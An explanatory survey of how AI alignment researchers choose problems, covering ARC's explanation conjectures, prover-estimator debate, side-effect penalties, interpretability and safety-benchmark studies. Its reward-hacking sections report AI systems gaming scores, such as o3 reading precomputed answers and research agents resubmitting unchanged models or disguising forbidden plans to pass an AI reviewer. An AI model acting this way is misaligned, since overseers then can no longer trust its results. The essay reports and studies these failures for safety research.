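From 2022, ARC focused on explaining why neural networks behave as they do. A neural network is a long calculation whose numerical settings, or weights, are adjusted during training. Someone who could explain why a network usually predicts that the diamond will appear on camera might be able to detect when it makes the same prediction for a different reason, such as a picture in front of the lens. ARC did not need people to understand the explanation, as long as a computer could use it.

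This plan assumes that such explanations exist. Timothy Gowers proposed that if an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. In a reversible circuit, different inputs always give different outputs. Let *P* be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

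A circuit that behaved like a random shuffle would almost never have this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in *n* zeros, and each has a chance of 1/2ⁿ of giving such an output, so the chance that none does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For *n* = 10 this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property for an obvious reason. One that flips every bit, for example, turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier satisfies two conditions:

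1. For every circuit with property *P*, there is a reasonably short text that makes the verifier accept the circuit.
2. For 99 per cent of random circuits, no text does.

The text serves as an explanation. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that "no" answers to NP problems also have short certificates. Most complexity theorists doubt that claim, but the conjecture is much weaker because it allows the verifier some errors.

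ARC's first version of the conjecture concerned ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could have satisfied it by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. ARC noticed this and changed the property to *P*, because an input that violates *P* can be too rare for sampling to find. ARC still thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason. A proof could therefore be another case of problem substitution, though ARC has said it would revise the statement if that happened. A refutation might be more informative, because it could lead ARC to give up its belief that neural networks are explainable. Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation.

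### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. Sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters, because a million tests will probably miss catastrophic behavior that occurs once in a billion cases.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates the alternative with the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰. As in the parity problem, each number gets +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The numbers from 1 to 8 give three +1s and five −1s. Treating these as a typical sample would give an estimate of −2/8 for the average over all the numbers. ARC would instead presume that the values are balanced and unrelated, count the unexamined numbers as zero on average, and estimate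 −2/2³⁰. If the presumption is wrong, ARC believes there would be a structural reason, which one could add to the estimate. The Riemann hypothesis supports the presumption here, because it implies that the sum of the values up to *x* is not much larger than √*x* in absolute value.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applies the idea to simple neural networks with random weights. Its method tracks the distribution of values through the network layer by layer, using summary statistics such as the average and the variance. For example, suppose a single unit outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. If the input follows a standard bell curve, a short calculation gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically miss this by about 0.006. For wide networks, the paper shows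 in theory and in experiments that the method is substantially more efficient than sampling. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest to improve it.

Random networks are a toy problem because they have the layers of a trained network but not what training puts into the weights, which is where any dangerous behaviour would be. Cryptography suggests that this difference matters. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would reveal. No method could explain a network scrambled in this way from its weights alone, so ARC hopes to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. ARC has not yet fully solved even one non-trivial problem of this type. The exact problems have also so far left out the part that was hardest to state, which is detecting when a familiar output is produced for an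 unfamiliar reason. This step is the closest link to ELK, and no one has turned it into a well-defined conjecture.

Critics have also doubted that anyone could find explanations for large networks. One defender, replying to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, argued that similar objections would seem to show that training can't work. A network has too few parameters to memorise separately that apples fall and that pears fall, so it needs general rules, and one might ask how training could detect when to look for one. Yet training does find such rules.

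Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he divides its plan into two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding these explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena, which he gives a less than even chance. Overall he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. Replying to a question in the comments, ARC said that it cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. This failure is easy to recognise because ARC has a fairly precise idea of what counts as an explanation.

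### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to judge work that is too complicated for people to check. Suppose one AI system writes a large piece of software and another claims that one function gives a wrong result. The first defends the function by citing a library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version is different. A human judge can settle the dispute by checking which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the code. Irving and his colleagues proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE.

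In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater exploits the fact that real debaters have limited computing power. The problem had already come up in experiments. For example, let *x* be a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that *x* is not prime without revealing a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one. A dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and will probably challenge a true one and lose.

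Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the false claim:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks the argument into *q* subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
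4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim for *d* rounds, until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

The prover earns a reward by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can find it. The estimator can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover has to pick at random and will usually land on a true subclaim, where the estimate is only a tenth too low, so it can gain little.

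The theorem has two parts. An honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1) against any estimator, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. For any prover, there is also an estimator with somewhat more computing power that limits the prover's average reward to

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(*d* + 1) + a small error.

Training for reward should therefore favour correct answers. The first part assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable, meaning ρ is small. The second part needs neither assumption, so when they fail, the protocol tends to reject true claims but still does not reward false ones.

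### What stability excludes

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be flawed to remove the majority. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that 50 or more are flawed is at most 4 per cent, even if the flaws tend to occur together. So ρ is 4 for any number of studies with the same two-thirds majority.

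In a mathematical proof, by contrast, every step has to be right, so an argument with *q* essential steps has ρ = *q*, the worst possible value. The number of debates needed to see a useful training signal grows like ρ^*d*. For such arguments, the new protocol therefore has no advantage in this respect over ordinary debate with an opponent who challenges subclaims at random, which needs about *q*^*d* debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest. The number of subclaims must also stay small, because the bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is about a billion for *q* = 10.

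The original main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected the definition and joined as coauthors, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026. The acknowledgements also credit Lean with helping to reveal gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof. As with Ackermann's procedure in the 1920s, the mistake could be found because the claim was stated exactly.

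The theorem deals directly with obfuscation, a hard part of supervising powerful systems, but it assumes that the human judge's final answers are correct and that training reaches the right kind of equilibrium. The paper leaves for future work systematic human errors and the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims, and it says that the wider safety argument still has many holes.

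In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where Irving was chief scientist, called on complexity theorists, game theorists and others to work on such problems. It set up the Alignment Project to fund this research, and some of the money supported ARC's work on random networks. According to 80,000 Hours, Irving has since co-founded Resolution, an organisation that researches the alignment of superintelligence. Open problems include whether the stability condition is necessary and how large the estimator has to be when ρ is fixed. A complexity theorist could work on either without knowing anything about neural networks. But the value of a better debate theorem would still depend on how real judges and trained systems behave, whereas finding a relation of the kind Julia Robinson wanted was certain to settle Hilbert's tenth problem.

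## Empirical problem lists in AI alignment

Empirical researchers in AI alignment choose problems they can study by training a model and measuring what it does. They need a test for each problem rather than a conjecture as exact as those of the Alignment Research Center, but a model can do well on a test without having the property its designers care about.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

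*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists five problems that can lead to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and proposes experiments that could start at once. Much of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, joined Geoffrey Irving two years later in proposing debate.

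| Problem | What the robot might do | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster | Have an agent move a block past fragile obstacles that change every time, without telling it to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Give an agent a way to distort its own perceptions, and check whether it still pursues the real goal |
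| Scalable oversight | Throw away lost property because it can seldom ask people | Show an agent its reward in only 10 per cent of training episodes, and compare how fast it learns |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Build varied simulations with catastrophes that a careful agent could predict |
| Distributional shift | Use methods from an office on a factory floor | Train a speech recogniser on standard recordings, and check whether it knows when it is unsure about noisy or accented speech |

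None of these problems is sharply posed, because an agent that passes a problem's experiment may still fail elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues presented the experiments as first steps. For example, if a method for avoiding side effects worked in toy environments, they wanted people to try it in real ones next.

### Side effects in grid worlds

Penalizing an agent for every change to the environment would discourage side effects, but it would also make the agent resist changes that other people make. One can instead penalize differences from how the world would have been if the agent had done nothing. Amodei and colleagues noted that even this is not straightforward, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

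*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind, turned the problem of side effects into a small game. An agent moves across a grid to reach a goal, but a box blocks the way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route, it can still put the box back. The agent's reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, while a hidden score also depends on what happens to the box. Standard learning algorithms did well on the visible reward and failed on the hidden score, as the designers expected, because nothing in them discourages side effects.

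Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a penalty that needs no list of fragile objects. They gave the agent some extra goals, which could be arbitrary, and penalised an action *a* by the average of

|*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|

over these goals. Here *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is how well the agent could still achieve goal *i* after the action, and *Q*ᵢ(nothing) is how well it could achieve the goal after doing nothing. Suppose one goal is to move the box to the middle of the room, which is worth 10 points. Pushing the box into the corner reduces the achievable score from 10 to 0, so this goal contributes 10 to the sum. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects in a larger game.

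*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. This reward alone can give the agent a reason to interfere with people, such as stopping someone from eating a meal to keep it available. The method therefore ignores future tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

Work on such penalties seems to have become rare after the early 2020s, when researchers turned to language models. These models learn from their training text that people dislike broken vases, and their most visible failures in conversation were different. The grid worlds were also a toy problem that included irreversible changes but mostly left out the question of which changes people mind. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that an agent has to weigh the value of everything around it against its objective. The problem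 remains, since an AI agent with access to someone's files can still delete the wrong ones.

### Reward hacking from games to deployed models

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. One cause is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that normally cleans more when it uses more bleach. If its designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain.

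Early cases came from games. In 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark described an agent that played a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. It still scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players.

Companies also train language models with rewards, so the problem now occurs in products too. A model rewarded when people like its answers can learn to flatter them, and one rewarded when its code passes tests can learn to write code that works only for those tests. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to write a fast program and wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring software had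 already computed.

Researchers still reported reward hacking in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) includes it among ten common failures, but does not include side effects. The paper also reports reward hacking by the AI agents that carried out the research, some of which resubmitted an unchanged model so that random variation might raise its score. Reward hacking probably remained a research problem because developers kept training with rewards, and every new source of reward gave models something new to exploit.

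### Legitimacy and recruitment

The 2016 list let machine-learning researchers discuss safety without first accepting claims about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues wrote that the discussion did not need extreme scenarios, which could make it too speculative. Other people adopted the list, which is the best evidence of its standing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes environments for four of the five problems, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* calls the paper a "landmark". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the list's categories and its example of a cleaning robot.

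There is much less evidence about whether the list drew new researchers into the field. Amodei and his co-author Chris Olah later helped found Anthropic, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, but all three were already interested in safety when they wrote the list. Many newcomers may have joined because AI systems were improving quickly. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had sizeable literatures before 2016, so for these two problems the list partly gathered existing work under a new heading.

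### Two hundred problems in interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. In December 2022 Neel Nanda began publishing a list of 200 concrete open problems in this field. He graded them by difficulty, and a beginner could try many of them on a small, free model.

One of Nanda's topics was superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more concepts than they have neurons. From 2023 the most popular tool for studying it was the sparse autoencoder. At any point in its calculation, a network holds a long list of numbers *x*, its activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, … and approximates *x* as

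*x*′ = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where most of the weights *f*ᵢ are 0 and none is negative. In a common version, training minimises

|*x* − *x*′|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term keeps the approximation accurate, and the second keeps the number of active directions small. Researchers hoped that each direction would correspond to a concept people understand, such as a language or a type of error in code.

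In January 2025 Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai and more than twenty others published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which consists mostly of broad questions rather than tasks for a beginner. They warned that sparse autoencoders leave out part of what the activations contain, that sparsity may be a poor proxy for interpretability, and that a dictionary of concepts does not explain how a network uses them.

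Two months later Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, reported negative results. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds absent from the training data. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations, was almost perfect. Detectors built on sparse autoencoders did worse, especially on the new kinds of request. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still thought they could help people explore a model. By the end of 2025 it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely towards problems where it could measure whether interpretability helps.

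The ease of working with sparse autoencoders is a likelier reason than Nanda's list for the field's crowding into one method. Anyone could train one on almost any network and report both terms of the formula, without showing that the result was useful for anything. Nanda's list ranged from toy language models to how networks change during training, and it appeared months before the results that made sparse autoencoders popular. It may have contributed indirectly by attracting newcomers who needed accessible projects, but nobody appears to have measured this.

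### Safety benchmarks and general capability

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks on which people compare models. If a model's score on a safety benchmark rises only because the model has become more capable, and its developer reports this as progress on safety, that is problem substitution. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how easily this can happen:

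1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and put the tests on a common scale.
2. They found the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varies most between models, which accounted for about 71 per cent of all the variation. This was each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

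| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
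| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between the tests of general ability was about 0.68. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. The Brier score, where lower is better, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time. But their Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the more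 accurate model looks better calibrated by this measure. In the study, rankings by Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

A high correlation does not prove that a benchmark fails to measure safety, since more capable models may really be safer in some respect. Ren and colleagues argue that in that case safety researchers should work on something else, because the problem will shrink as models improve. They also warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

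Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, objected that the correlations depend on the choice of models. Newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety training, so the two could rise together without either causing the other. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the negative correlation for WMDP could become positive. The researchers agreed that correlations do not show causation and may change, but defended them as a practical starting point.

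Later studies support the warning about formulas. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether a recorded series of actions is unsafe. The correlation with a general-knowledge test was 0.71 when they averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted just the safe ones. R-Judge's official score also rewards a program that answers "unsafe" every time. Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, this program scores

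2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69,

which was higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

The benchmarks also ranked models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first of 18 on AgentHarm and last at recognising safe records on R-Judge. AgentHarm measures how little of a harmful task an agent completes, regardless of whether it refuses, so the model may have done well partly because it was too weak to finish the tasks.

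*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three abilities to describe the results. Strict models did well on several tests of refusing harmful requests but badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether they also refuse harmless ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks. Those that claim to test the same capability ranked models similarly, but those that claim to test the same safety property, such as refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content, often ranked them differently. This may be because a concept such as bias has several parts, but it also lets a developer choose a flattering benchmark and report only that score. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) lists 195 safety benchmarks to choose from.

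### Automated researchers and ten specified failures

Benchmarks also let researchers automate the search for remedies. Chen and colleagues gave this task to agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. For each of the ten failures, which also included deception and sycophancy, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small model, and received the trained model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

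A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's result from 0.6 to 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, scored 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that scored 0.5 on two benchmarks and 0 on the third therefore scored 0 overall. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

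For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in most cases they reduced the failure in simulated conversations. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. This is direct evidence that agents given a single test are prone to raising the score instead of fixing the failure, and that using several different tests makes this harder.

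For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which tends to be too high when scores are noisy. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also ran 30 searches that started from the human ideas and 30 that did not, and the two groups did about equally well.

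The study found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4 per cent. Some agents resubmitted unchanged models, built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI model that reviewed it. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on reward could evade their checks.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent in an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Nobody has tested whether such gains persist after long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

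### Choosing what is easy to measure

Critics often object that people who write empirical lists choose problems that are easy to measure. Chen and colleagues partly concede this. They chose failures with public benchmarks, and they contrast these with eliciting latent knowledge, where people cannot easily tell whether a method has worked. If a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, their agents have nothing to optimise. Experiments on failures that appear only after days of work would also be slow.

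Automation could make this bias worse, because an agent in their study cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, argues that alignment research includes important tasks that people cannot supervise well. Automated researchers could make systematic errors in these tasks that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe system is safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

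The reply is that measurable problems build skills and expose errors. For example, a Google DeepMind team that knew how to build sparse autoencoders compared them with a simpler method and learned that they were a poor tool for its work on harmful requests. Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding empirical work, because plausible verbal arguments were bad at predicting which benchmarks would correlate with capability. That is a good reason to measure the correlations, but it is weak evidence about failures that have no benchmark. The claim about skills is also hard to assess, because nobody seems to have checked whether people who start with measurable problems later do better on those that aren't measurable.

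### Lists of 2025 and 2026

Recent lists are often broader than the 2016 list. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) placed alignment beside economic disruption and geopolitics, and hoped for partial solutions to "suitably sharpened versions" of each problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws on both technical work, such as tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves, and proposals for outside audits and cooperation between rival countries.

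Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) shows how unevenly researchers spread their attention. It lists 13 problems, based on a 2023 list by the researcher davidad, and counts the research agendas that could address each one. The problem of goals that generalise wrongly to new situations, which is closely related to distributional shift, has the most agendas, with 29. The problem of AI systems that could fool human supervisors has 26, and the difficulty of specifying human values has 24.

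Only one agenda addresses the worry that preventing a catastrophe may require dangerous capabilities, and none addresses the possibility that it requires plans too complex for people to check. These counts don't measure how many people work on an agenda or how well it is going. A problem may have no agenda because researchers have neglected it, or because some doubt that it is real and those who take it seriously have not found an experiment to start with.
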